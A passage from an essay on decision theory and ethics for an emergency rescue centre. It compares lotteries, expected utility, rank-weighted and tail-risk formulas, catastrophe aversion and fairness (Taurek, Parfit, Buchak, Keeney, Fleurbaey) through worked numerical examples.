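Frick's view has more trouble with larger numbers. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and he concedes that at some number like this we ought to let Jones die. He explains this by adding a separate reason based on people's wellbeing in general. Francis imagines a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers unless you prevent it, in which case a Californian called Ted will die instead. Each New Yorker's claim rests on only a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death,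 so the pure ex ante view favours saving Ted. Francis thinks this is plainly false. He also doubts that we need individual claims if the reason about wellbeing has to give the right answer whenever they don't.

Francis's own proposal keeps both individual claims and totals. The rescuer decides whether a claim is large enough to count by looking at the worst that could happen to the person, so a small risk of death still counts against a certain death. The rescuer then multiplies each claim by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose that 100 Texans face certain death and there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will die. The New Yorkers' claims count, and after this discounting they are equivalent to 800 certain deaths, against 100 in Texas, so the rescuer should protect New York.

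The proposal implies that it can be right to prevent a migraine for everyone in Texas rather than save the life of one randomly chosen Californian, provided there are enough Texans. Francis accepts this awkward consequence and compares it to in-flight entertainment. He roughly estimates from the industry's share of the world economy that pollution from making the equipment could cause 100 to 330 deaths a year, yet it is far from obvious that manufacturers should stop.

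Francis's version and ordinary ex ante limited aggregation give the same result in the rescue case, since a 50% chance of rescue counts on both. The choice between them would matter if Accident 2 were a one-in-ten-thousand chance of saving 30,000 people. The expected number saved would be three, but the ordinary version would probably discard all 30,000 claims as too small.

### What a lottery costs

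Some people think that both the numbers and the lone victim should have some influence, which suggests a lottery. If the centre goes to Accident 1 with probability q, the expected number of lives saved is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1.5 = 1.5 − 0.5q. Giving the lone victim a chance of q therefore lowers the expected number of lives saved by 0.5q, compared with always going to the other accident.

| Rule | Chance of going to Accident 1 | Expected lives saved | Lone victim's chance | Chance for each of the three |
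|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the strongest claim | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 1.25 | 50% | 25% |
| Weight the lottery by expected lives, 40 to 60 | 40% | 1.3 | 40% | 30% |
| Equalise everyone's chance of survival | 33% | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| Always choose the larger expected number | 0% | 1.5 | 0% | 50% |

Taurek wanted the coin toss to give each person an equal chance of survival, but it doesn't do so here. Both accidents are equally likely to get the team, but a team at Accident 2 succeeds only half the time, so the lone victim is twice as likely to survive as each of the others. To give all four the same chance, the centre has to send the team to Accident 2 with probability two-thirds. This also saves more lives on average than the coin toss or the weighted lottery, so someone who cares about equal chances has no reason to prefer either of them here.

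Over a thousand such calls, tossing a coin would save on average 250 fewer lives than always choosing the larger expected number, and the weighted lottery would save 200 fewer. This is the strongest reply to anyone who favours a lottery. Parfit adds that the lottery doesn't remove the unfairness it is meant to cure. David is unlucky that five people need the drug he needs, but tossing a coin only moves the bad luck to somebody else.

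Parfit grants that giving people a chance is worth something but believes the lives at stake matter more. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks the chance can matter more when the groups are nearly the same size. If a rescuer must choose between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001, a coin toss saves half a life fewer on average and gives a million people a chance they would not otherwise have. In the rescue case, it saves a quarter of a life fewer on average and gives one person a chance.

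A weighted lottery avoids the worst result of Taurek's view. If the team could save either one person or fifty for certain, a coin toss would save 24.5 fewer lives on average than always choosing the fifty, while a lottery weighted one to fifty would save just under one fewer. If choosing the smaller group would save a lives in expectation and choosing the larger would save b, the weighted lottery's expected loss is a(b − a)/(a + b), which is always less than a. Critics can still ask what the centre would tell fifty families if the one person wins. Defenders answer that always choosing the larger number means telling the lone victim's family that he never had a chance, however narrow the margin.

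### Whether a public body may run one

Taurek recognises that a public rescue centre is in a different position from someone deciding who gets his own drug. He imagines a volcanic island with many people at the north end and a few in the south, and a Coast Guard captain who can't reach both in time. The ship belongs to the islanders, so the captain should follow a policy they could all accept in advance. If they don't know where they will be when the volcano erupts, they can all accept saving the larger number, because it gives each of them the best chance.

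The same reasoning applies to the rescue case. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four victims has a 37.5% chance of survival if the centre always chooses the option expected to save more people, 32.5% under the weighted lottery and about 31% with a coin toss. So Taurek's argument can support a public centre that maximises expected lives saved, even though he denies that more deaths are a worse outcome.

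However, the argument depends on people not knowing which group they will be in. A farmer at the end of a long valley knows that any accident there will probably have only one victim. Taurek says the islanders in the south could reasonably hold out for a more equal policy, a smaller contribution or some benefit elsewhere. He thinks it would be sophistry to tell them that saving the north is simply the better outcome.

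A public body could run a lottery for such people. The random draw in the UK's liver scheme is a precedent. The draw would have to be quick, and the centre would have to record it so that no dispatcher could repeat it until they liked the result. But the centre could also compensate the farmer in ways that lose fewer lives, such as lower charges or a rescue post in the valley. Parfit similarly suggests that if the rescue service will always save the five, they should pay David's share.

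## Writing a risk attitude as a formula

A centre that chooses by the total number of lives saved still needs a rule for choosing when that total is uncertain. Several formulas can lead it to choose the certain rescue at Accident 1, but they lead to different choices in other cases, and some produce absurd results.

### Two reasons to take the certain rescue

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup than toss a coin for two cups or none. One can't tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys each cup as much as the one before, but wants to be sure of getting some coffee.

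Dispatchers who choose Accident 1 could differ in the same way. Suppose Maya thinks saving a second or third person adds less value than saving the first. Omar thinks all three count the same, but he won't risk saving nobody. Only Omar shows pure risk aversion. A designer could tell them apart by asking how much each would spend to save a third person for certain. Maya would spend less than she would to save the first person, while Omar would spend the same.

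On the substantive reading, utility measures how good an outcome is, and expected utility theory cannot accommodate Omar's attitude to risk. The theory uses only utilities and probabilities, and his view of the case already determines both. If each life adds the same amount of good, Accident 2 has the higher expected utility, so Omar must either go there or give up the idea that lives count equally.

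On the formal reading, Omar's utilities come from his choices. The designer assigns 0 to saving nobody and 1 to saving three people, then asks Omar what chance of saving three, with nobody saved otherwise, he would find as good as saving one person for certain. If he answers 60%, saving one person gets a utility of 0.6, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. This doesn't mean he thinks saving one person is worth 60% as much as saving three, so he can be purely risk averse and still maximise expected utility.

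The drawback of the formal reading is that expected utility theory gives little advice. Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* (2019) explains that people whose preferences satisfy the theory's axioms already maximise expected utility by following those preferences. People whose preferences break the axioms have no utility function to maximise. A designer who adopts this reading therefore has to get the right utility curve from somebody's choices, rather than by thinking about the value of lives.

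Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep values and risk attitudes separate. They add a third diner, Tate, who is risk neutral but dislikes the food at the fashionable restaurant. Tate and Kate both book the mediocre one, and a single utility function could represent either of them. But if the fashionable restaurant started taking reservations, only Kate would switch to it.

### Curving the utility function

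The simplest curved score is n^a, where n is the number of people saved and a is between 0 and 1. Accident 1 scores 1 and Accident 2 scores 0.5 × 3^a. Accident 2 scores higher if 3^a is more than 2, so a must exceed ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.631. The square root has a = 0.5, so it favours the certain rescue at Accident 1. In Thoma's 34% variant, the threshold rises to 0.982, so almost any curve sends the team to Accident 1.

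Another common choice is the exponential score, 1 − e^(−kn), where a larger k means more risk aversion. Writing x for e^(−k), the gamble has the higher expected score if 0.5(1 − x³) > 1 − x. Dividing both sides by 0.5(1 − x) leaves 1 + x + x² > 2, which holds when x is above 0.618. The switching point is therefore k = 0.481, and the centre gambles when k is lower.

With a power score, counting 100 people who were never at risk can change the choice, as it did for the square root when the centre counted the whole district. This can't happen with an exponential score, because counting the extra 100 people shrinks every difference between scores by the same factor.

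But the exponential score is sensitive to scale. At k = 0.3, the centre prefers a 50% chance of saving three people to saving one for certain, because the expected scores are 0.297 and 0.259. If there are ten times as many people at each accident, it chooses the certain rescue. The score can never exceed 1, and saving ten people scores 0.9502, so the centre would choose saving ten for certain over a 95% chance of saving a million. A designer who chose k for ordinary ambulance calls and reused it in a flood could get this result without noticing.

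The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that curved utility functions have a related problem with money. If someone who maximises expected utility would turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, however rich they were, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount at all. This is because a curve that bends enough to reject the small bet at every level of wealth is almost flat after a few thousand dollars. Power utility avoids this problem because it gets straighter as wealth grows, so a rich enough person would accept the small bet.

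### Weighting outcomes by rank

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities. Her rule ranks the outcomes from worst to best and starts with the utility of the worst, which the agent is sure to get. For each step up, it adds the improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well:

Rank-weighted expected utility = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

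The risk function r never decreases, and it satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. An agent with r(p) = p² is risk averse, because it gives an improvement with probability p a weight of p², which is less than p whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1.

With one point per life, Accident 1 scores 1 and Accident 2 scores 3 × r(0.5), so Accident 2 scores higher if r(0.5) exceeds one third. If r(p) = p², Accident 2 scores 0.75 and the team goes to Accident 1. Omar can use this formula and still hold that every life counts the same.

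In an example from Buchak with more outcomes, a worker can take a dull job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up, where the possible utilities are 1, 4, 6 and 7, with probabilities of 20%, 50%, 29% and 1%. At the start-up, the worker is sure of at least 1, has an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of a further 1. Ordinary expected utility is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01, just above the dull job's 4, so the worker would choose the start-up. Squaring the 80%, 30% and 1% reduces the start-up's value to 3.10, while taking their square roots raises it to 4.88.

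Easwaran (2026) writes the same sum with one weight for each outcome in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. Each outcome's weight is r(the chance of doing at least that well) minus r(the chance of doing better). At Accident 2, r(p) = p² gives saving three a weight of 0.25 and saving nobody a weight of 0.75, although each has a 50% chance. This version is probably easier to explain to a dispatcher.

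In the formula r(p) = p^c, exponents above 1 make an agent risk averse. The appendix by Clatterbuck and colleagues states that exponents below 1 do so, so anyone coding the rule should check the direction of the exponent. The appendix's worked example is correct. It squares the probability of winning a coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100, which lowers the value of the toss from 50 to −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25. Under this formula, the centre gambles at Accident 2 if c is below 1.585.

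Since r changes the weight of probabilities and not the value of lives, neither bystanders nor scale affects the choice when the score is linear in lives. Using r also avoids Rabin's problem. With r(0.5) = 0.47 and utility linear in money, an agent turns down the bet of $110 against $100 but will risk $1,000 for a prize of $1,128 or more. Anyone who wants scale to matter, and thinks a gamble is acceptable with one life at stake but not with a thousand, can combine r with a curved utility function.

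Bottomley and Williamson proposed a rival formula that weights outcomes by how good they are instead of by rank. It multiplies each probability by a weight w(n), which is smaller for better outcomes, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If w(0) is 1, the gamble scores higher when w(3) is above 0.5. Their example weight function for money, w(x) = 1/(1 + ⁴√x), gives w(3) = 0.43 when applied to lives, so Accident 2 scores 0.90.

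### Averaging the worst cases

Roboticists often use the tail average, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR. The designer chooses a fraction α, and the system averages the outcomes over only that worst fraction of cases. In Accident 2, nobody is saved in the worst half of cases, so the score is 0 for any α up to 50%. For larger α, the score is 3(α − 0.5)/α, which exceeds 1 when α is above 75%. Setting α to 100% averages all cases and gives the usual 1.5.

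Some software defines the setting as the share of cases left out, so 0.95 can mean either the worst 95% of cases, which gives a score of 1.42 at Accident 2, or the worst 5%, which gives 0.

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone support rules built from tail averages. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and asks each owner for a deposit to cover possible damage. They argue that a sensible deposit satisfies six axioms. For example, it should never be smaller for a robot whose damage would cost more in every outcome, and it should double if every cost doubles. They cite a theorem that any rule satisfying all six axioms is a weighted mix of tail averages. The argument is convincing for money, but the doubling axiom rules out being more careful when more lives are at stake.

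A tail average is a special case of Buchak's formula in which r stays at zero until p reaches 1 − α and then rises in a straight line. Designers can also combine a tail average with the ordinary average. If the centre gives weight w to the average of the worst half of cases and 1 − w to the average of all cases, Accident 2 scores 1.5(1 − w), and the gamble has the higher score if w is below one third.

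### Subtracting a penalty for spread

Another popular formula in robotics is the mean minus λ times the variance, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Both outcomes of the gamble at Accident 2 are 1.5 away from the mean, so its variance is 2.25 and its score is 1.5 − 2.25λ. The gamble has the higher score if λ is below 0.222.

This formula is also sensitive to scale because variance squares the distances from the mean. If ten times as many people are at each accident, the mean rises tenfold, the variance rises a hundredfold, and the switching point falls to 0.022.

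### Setting a minimum standard

A designer can set a limit on risk instead of scoring it. For example, the centre could choose the option with the highest expected number of lives saved among those with at least a 90% chance of saving someone. Only Accident 1 meets that requirement. The centre would choose Accident 2 if the required chance were 50% or lower.

A rule like this is easy to explain and audit, but its decision changes abruptly at the threshold. If the chance of saving three at Accident 2 is 89.9%, the centre rejects that option, although it would save 2.70 people on average. At 90% the centre accepts it. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the estimate can therefore reduce the average number of lives saved by 1.7. The rule violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, under which some chance of saving three would be exactly as good as saving one for certain.

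Sometimes no option meets the standard. Suppose the chance of saving the person at Accident 1 falls to 85%, while Accident 2 still offers a 50% chance of saving three. The planning software then reports that the problem has no solution, and the centre needs a fallback. If the centre chooses the option closest to meeting the standard, it sends the team to Accident 1. If it drops the standard and maximises the average number of lives saved, it sends the team to Accident 2, so a drop in the safer option's chance of success makes it switch to the riskier one.

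Majumdar and Pavone point out that such limits also ignore how bad the failures are. They compare two sets of possible costs, 1, 2 and 3 in the first and 1, 1.99 and ten billion in the second, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% in each. A robot that compares only the lowest cost it has at most a 30% chance of exceeding would choose the second set, because 1.99 is less than 2. They think probability limits suit yes-or-no events such as collisions. "At least one survivor" is also a yes-or-no event, but a standard of 90 survivors out of 100 would treat saving 89 and saving nobody as the same failure.

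### The dominance test

One option dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of saving n or more people for every number n, and a higher chance for some n. A centre's designers should want it to choose the dominant option, whatever their attitude to risk.

Suppose at a third accident the team is sure to save one person and also has a 10% chance of saving ten more. This option dominates saving exactly one for certain, since it never saves fewer people and sometimes saves more. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 9. At λ = 2/9, the switching point in the rescue case, the variance formula scores it 2 − 2 = 0. Saving exactly one for certain scores 1, so the centre turns down a chance of saving ten more people that would put the first rescue at no risk.

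With a smaller λ, the same problem starts at a larger number of people. If the 10% chance is of saving m more people, the mean rises by 0.1m and the penalty is 0.09λm², which is larger whenever m exceeds 1.11/λ. Even at λ = 0.01, the centre refuses a 10% chance of saving 112 more people, even though it has no downside. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example with two robot controllers, where the formula picks the one that never costs less and sometimes costs more. They also list the formula as failing the axiom about adding a fixed cost. That seems to be a mistake, since a fixed cost raises the mean and doesn't change the variance.

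Penalising only the outcomes below the mean fixes the dominance problem. The standard semi-deviation squares those shortfalls, averages them over all cases and takes the square root, which gives 1.06 at Accident 2. If the centre subtracts c times this figure from the mean, it chooses the gamble when c is below 0.471. At c = 0.471, Accident 3 scores 1.55, which is above 1.

Tail averages never rank a dominated option above the one that dominates it, but they can rank the two equally. The worst 75% of cases at the third accident all save exactly one person, so the extra chance doesn't raise the average of those cases. If the centre averages the worst 50% of cases, a 50% chance of saving three ties with leaving the team at base. Easwaran explains that a rule respects dominance fully only if every outcome has a positive weight. The tail average gives the best cases no weight. Buchak's general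 definition allows this because r doesn't have to rise everywhere. Mixing in a little of the ordinary average breaks these ties.

Expected utility passes the test with any utility function that keeps rising with the number of people saved. Exponential utility can still fail in practice. At k = 0.481, double-precision arithmetic rounds the score to exactly 1 once the team saves about 80 people, so saving 100 and saving 1,000 get the same score. Bottomley and Williamson's formula passes with their example weights but fails if the weights fall too fast as the number saved rises. For example, with w(n) = 1/(1 + n²), a 50% chance of saving three people scores 0.27, while a 50% chance of saving 300 scores only 0.003.

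### The case for expected utility

Dominance doesn't settle the choice between curved utility and Buchak's rule. Defenders of expected utility rely mainly on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when both come with the same chance of some third result.

Buchak's rule breaks this axiom. Suppose the chance of saving three at Accident 2 is 60% and r(p) = p². Accident 2 scores 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, so the centre prefers it to saving one person for certain. Suppose also that the road to Accident 2 crosses a bridge that has a 50% chance of being closed. If it is closed, the team will go to Accident 1 and save one person. The centre must plan where to send the team if the bridge is open.

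| Plan if the bridge is open | Possible results | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Accident 1 | One saved for certain | 1 |
| Go to Accident 2 | Three saved (30%), one saved (50%), nobody saved (20%) | 0.64 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 = 0.82 |

The centre plans to go to Accident 1. If the bridge then turns out to be open, it recalculates, values Accident 2 at 1.08 and Accident 1 at 1, and abandons its plan to go to Accident 2 instead. Under expected utility, the possibility of a closed bridge adds the same amount to the value of both plans, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

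This inconsistency can lead the centre to choose a worse option. If the centre can predict its change of mind, it will send the team to Accident 1 now rather than wait for news about the bridge, even if the delay itself does no harm. It would also accept a binding commitment to Accident 1 that lowers the chance of saving the person there to 95%. The commitment scores 0.95² = 0.90, which is better than 0.82, although going to Accident 1 without it would have saved that person for certain. The economist Peter Hammond proved a general result of this kind in 1988. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, people who don't maximise expected utility must over time be either inconsistent or sensitive to something other than consequences.

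*Decision Theory* also reports an argument by Richard Pettigrew for the substantive reading. If utility includes everything you care about, your best estimate of how much you will get should guide your choice. For any estimate that weights the possible utilities differently from their probabilities, some expected value would be closer to the truth whatever happens. That is a good reason to estimate with averages, but Omar can agree that the average is 1.5 and still object to risking the one life he could be sure of saving.

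Buchak replies that, besides having utilities and probabilities, an agent has to decide how much weight to give a guaranteed benefit relative to a merely possible one. One answer is to weight benefits in proportion to their probability, but she argues that nobody has shown this to be the only rational answer. Her axioms are weaker than those of expected utility theory, which is a special case of her theory.

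She relies partly on a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version there are 100 lottery tickets, and people make two choices:

| Choice | Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First | Risky | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Second | Safe | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second | Risky | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

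Many people choose the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. No utility function can produce this pattern, because tickets 1–89 pay the same under both options within each choice, and each option's payoffs on the other tickets are the same in both choices. Leonard Savage and John Broome argue that our reasons for choosing must come from the cases where the options differ. Buchak answers that people can reasonably care about certainty, which depends on all the tickets together.

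The fact that many people share this pattern is weak support for putting it into a machine, because people also make choices that hardly anyone would want a rescue centre to copy. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an example from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about an epidemic expected to kill 600 people. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of people chose to save 200 for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

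Defenders of expected utility can also allow for the Allais pattern by describing the outcomes more fully. On their description, losing with ticket 100 is worse if you could have had a million dollars for certain, because you would regret your choice. In the rescue case, the centre could include this regret by giving a negative score to saving nobody after passing up a certain rescue. If that score is −x, Accident 2 has an expected score of 1.5 − 0.5x, so the centre chooses Accident 1 only if x is above 1. The regret would then have to be worse than another death, which is hard to believe. Critics add that if we can always redescribe outcomes like this, the axioms no longer rule anything out.

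A designer who uses Buchak's rule could make the centre stick to its original plan, which is easier for software than for people. But when the bridge is open, the centre would then go to Accident 1 only because the bridge might have been closed. Majumdar and Pavone reject this kind of reasoning, holding that a robot's decisions shouldn't depend on scenarios it knows can no longer happen. Their objection has little force if the centre makes one isolated choice, but the problem is a real drawback of building in pure risk aversion if the centre plans, gets news and plans again.

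### What each formula is sensitive to

In this table, Buchak's rule counts each life saved as one point and uses r(p) = p². The minimum standard is a 90% chance of saving at least one person.

| Formula | Does adding bystanders to every outcome matter? | Does multiplying all the numbers by ten matter? | Effect of improving the best outcome | Can a result common to both options change the choice? |
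|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | No | No | Counts in full | No |
| Power utility | Yes | No | Counts less as numbers grow | No |
| Exponential utility | No | Yes | Counts for almost nothing near the ceiling | No |
| Buchak's rule | No | No | Counts, with a reduced weight | Yes |
| Tail average | No | No | May count for nothing | Yes |
| Mean minus λ × variance | No | Yes | Can lower the score | Yes |
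| Minimum standard | Yes, if the centre counts them as saved | No | Counts only if the option qualifies | Yes |

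## Equal chances against the risk of many deaths at once

None of these formulas uses information about who bears the risk. A specifier might want the centre to spread risk evenly and also to avoid accidents that kill many people together, a preference called catastrophe aversion. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, illustrates this preference with the Kaprun train accident, which killed 155 people and led Austria to hold two days of national mourning. By contrast, few people would call the 552 deaths on Austria's roads in 2010 a catastrophe.

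In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) proved that if people's risks are independent, no utility function over the number of deaths can favor both equalizing people's chances of dying and avoiding many deaths at once.

### Keeney's theorem

Suppose Ann and Bob have swallowed poison and the centre has one dose of antidote. A full dose is sure to save whoever takes it, half a dose gives a 50% chance of survival, and anyone who gets none will die. If Bob gets the full dose, he will live and Ann will die. If they share it, each has an independent 50% risk of death. One person dies on average either way, but sharing brings a 25% chance that both die.

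For the general case, let Ann's risk of death be p and Bob's q. The chance that neither dies is (1 − p)(1 − q), the chance that both die is pq, and the chance that exactly one dies is p + q − 2pq. If u₀, u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of no, one and two deaths, collecting terms gives:

Expected utility = u₀ + (p + q)(u₁ − u₀) + pq(u₂ − 2u₁ + u₀)

The sum p + q is the expected number of deaths. If it stays at 1, only pq can change, and pq grows as the risks become more equal. It is 0 when one person bears all the risk, 0.09 when the split is 90% to 10%, and 0.25 when the risks are equal. A centre that always favours more equal risks therefore needs u₂ − 2u₁ + u₀ to be positive, which means the second death must lower the score by less than the first. Such a function is convex and makes the centre risk seeking about deaths.

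Catastrophe aversion instead requires a concave function. A catastrophe-averse centre prefers one certain death to a 50% chance of two, so u₁ must exceed ½u₀ + ½u₂, which makes u₂ − 2u₁ + u₀ negative. If the score is linear in deaths, this expression is zero and the centre is indifferent between the two ways of using the antidote.

The result also holds for larger groups. Pick any two people and suppose that k of the others are sure to die and the rest are safe. The same algebra applies to the utilities of k, k + 1 and k + 2 deaths, so the function must be convex over its whole range.

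Making the centre risk-averse about the number of survivors can lead it to save Bob and let Ann die rather than give each of them an even chance. The expected square root of the number of survivors is 1 if the centre saves Bob and 0.85 if it shares the antidote. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² gives 1 and 0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 0.63. Both formulas favour saving Bob, although they depend only on how many people survive.

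### When one person's fate depends on another's

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, object that real catastrophes rarely involve independent risks, and extend the analysis to dependent ones. For two people, the formula now uses c, the chance that both die, in place of pq. The centre can change c without changing either person's risk.

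| Use of the antidote | Risk of death, Ann and Bob | Chance that both die | Minus the square root of deaths (convex) | Minus deaths squared (concave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose to Bob | 100%, 0% | 0% | −1 | −1 |
| Toss a coin for the full dose | 50%, 50% | 0% | −1 | −1 |
| Half a dose each, independent chances | 50%, 50% | 25% | −0.85 | −1.5 |
| Half a dose each, from a batch that works for both or neither | 50%, 50% | 50% | −0.71 | −2 |

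The coin toss escapes Keeney's conflict. It gives Ann and Bob equal chances, and exactly one of them dies.

The table also shows that a convex function is a poor way to build fairness into the centre. It scores the three equal-risk options differently, and it scores the coin toss no higher than choosing Bob. The score rises with the chance that nobody dies, which happens to go up with equality when the risks are independent.

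Whether it is better for people to face a risk together depends a lot on who would be left behind. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, note that the US president and vice president don't travel together, in case one crash kills both. They also quote the economist Thomas Schelling on a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, knowing that one is defective but not which. Schelling thought they should all take the same plane. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide up, but flying together nearly removes the risk that any of them will be bereaved.

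### Diamond's objection and a term for fairness

Tossing a coin between two people and choosing Bob outright both leave one person dead, so any function of the total number of deaths must score them equally. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the fair toss is better. His example appears in *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) as a choice between giving Ann a prize and flipping a coin for it.

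Even if utility depends on people's identities, a coin toss between two outcomes can't have a higher expected utility than both. Its expected utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, so it can at most equal the higher one.

The philosopher John Broome answers that the description of the outcomes is incomplete. He argues that dying after losing a fair draw is less bad than dying because someone chose Bob, so the two deaths should get different scores. Fleurbaey accepts that if fair chances matter, the original numbers must have left something out. Software would then have to base the score on how the centre made its decision as well as on who survived.

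In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) put fairness into the utility model directly. Their model covers the number of deaths, equality in the deaths that result and equality in the risks people face beforehand. A stripped-down version for Ann and Bob is:

Score = −(expected deaths) − k × (gap between their risks)

If k is 0.5, choosing Bob scores −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and tossing a coin scores −1, so the centre tosses the coin.

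If the coin favours Bob, giving him the antidote now scores −1.5, since Ann is certain to die, while another toss scores −1. The centre therefore keeps tossing until the poison kills them both. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered this well-known criticism by arguing that decisions may depend on the past, so a centre that has already held one fair draw has no reason to hold another. Keeney and Winkler's approach fits that reply because it evaluates whole strategies, and "toss once, then obey the coin" is a strategy. The centre must then commit to the strategy and not recalculate halfway through.

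Fleurbaey makes a more damaging objection, that a rule like this can favour an option whose every possible result is worse. Suppose the toss takes long enough to give a third patient a 20% chance of dying. The toss then scores −1.2, which still beats −1.5. But however the coin lands, one of the two dies, and the third patient has been put at risk only to make the draw fair. Someone who agrees with Broome will say that the fairness was worth it, but they should at least check how many extra deaths the rule accepts. With k = 0.5, it accepts up to half an extra death on average to close the gap completely.

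### One of three for certain, or perhaps all three

Suppose three divers are stuck in a flooded cave. The team can bring one of them out for certain, chosen by lot, or try to pump out the water, which has a 50% chance of saving all three and otherwise saves nobody. The totals are the same as in Thoma's rescue case. A function of totals therefore ranks the options the same way in both cases, so a centre that is risk averse enough to go to Accident 1 must bring out one diver here.

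Every diver would want the centre to use the pump, because it raises each one's chance of survival from a third to a half. Even cautious divers would want this, since each can only live or die, and a higher chance of living is better. If the centre scores outcomes by the square root of the number of survivors, it overrules all three divers whenever the pump's chance of success is between 33% and 58%. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² gives exactly the same range.

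Other curves would only move the upper limit. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individuals' utilities if each person's interests follow expected utility, society's ranking does too, and society's ranking matches any comparison on which everyone's interests agree.

The example of the divers gives a short proof of a special case. Let v(n) be the score for n survivors, with v(0) = 0 and v(3) = 3.

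1. Saving one diver by lot gives each a one-third chance. So does a pump with a one-third chance of saving all three. The divers have no reason to prefer either, so the scores must be equal, and v(1) = ⅓ × 3 = 1.
2. Saving two by lot gives each a two-thirds chance, the same as a pump that works two times in three. So v(2) = ⅔ × 3 = 2.

The score is a straight line, which makes the centre risk neutral about lives.

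If the risk-averse centre follows the divers when they all agree and uses its cautious score otherwise, its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose there is a third option, rescuing one particular diver, Carl. The centre prefers the pump to the lot because every diver does. It prefers rescuing Carl to the pump because Carl disagrees with the others, so the cautious score decides. Rescuing Carl and drawing lots tie on totals, and anyone who accepts Diamond's point will break the tie in favour of the lot. The centre then prefers the lot to rescuing Carl, rescuing Carl to the pump, and the pump to the lot.

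The conflict arises only when the divers' fates are linked. When risks are independent, lowering anyone's risk improves every score that falls as deaths rise, so a cautious centre never overrules a unanimous group. In *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012) likewise find more scope for respecting both individual prospects and final outcomes when each person can only live or die than in Harsanyi's general setting.

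One good reason to take the certain rescue remains. Stefánsson imagines a remote village that would struggle to replace its only two doctors. Suppose our three divers are a village's only doctors, and losing all of them would lead to x further deaths. The pump then saves 1.5 − 0.5x people on average, which is worse than saving one for certain if x is above 1. The villagers are also affected, so the doctors' agreement is no longer the agreement of everyone with something at risk. If x is above 1, a risk-neutral centre that counts the villagers' deaths will choose to rescue one doctor for certain, even if its score is linear in lives saved. When the worry about catastrophe is about further deaths like these, it seems better to count them than to make the score nonlinear.

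### Fleurbaey's ex post reply

Fleurbaey rejects Harsanyi's demand that society follow the interests people share before the outcome is known. In his view, people often agree only because nobody knows what will happen. If the divers knew that the pump would fail and that Carl would win the draw, Carl would want the draw. Following the divers' unanimous request respects their uninformed preferences but may go against what they would want if they were informed.

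Fleurbaey's own rule ranks the pump higher, even though the preceding point might sound like a defence of the cautious centre. He scores each unequal outcome by the equal outcome that would be just as good, which economists call its equally distributed equivalent, and then takes the expected value. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the square root expresses dislike of inequality, an outcome's score is the square of the average square root of these values. Saving one diver of three scores (⅓)² = 0.11, while the pump scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Any other degree of inequality aversion gives the same choice, because the equivalent cannot exceed the average, which is one third when one diver lives.

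This rule favours outcomes in which people share the same fate, so it makes the centre accept catastrophes, as Rheinberger and Treich point out. In Thoma's case, with four people at risk, saving one scores (¼)² = 0.0625 and saving three scores (¾)² = 0.5625. The centre would go to Accident 2 for any chance of success above 11%, even though an 11% chance saves only a third of a life on average. Few people who ask for fairness would want that. The effect is smaller if the score includes the years people have already lived. If each victim will have lived 40 years if they die now and 80 if rescued, the switching point rises to 30%, not far below the risk-neutral 33%.

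Fleurbaey also admits that under his rule, people can influence a decision that doesn't affect them, even if they are already dead. He proves that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the centre must follow a group's common interest when the group shares one risk and everyone else's position is fixed. If the centre must also never reject an option that turns out better in every possible case, the only rule it can use is a weighted sum of utilities.

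Economists and philosophers still disagree about which condition to give up. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, Adler (2025) defends both utilitarianism and a form of prioritarianism based on final outcomes rather than chances. The worked example in Rheinberger and Treich shows that, for identical people who either live or die, both views are neutral about catastrophes because each person saved adds the same amount, however many others survive.

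### Naming the concern

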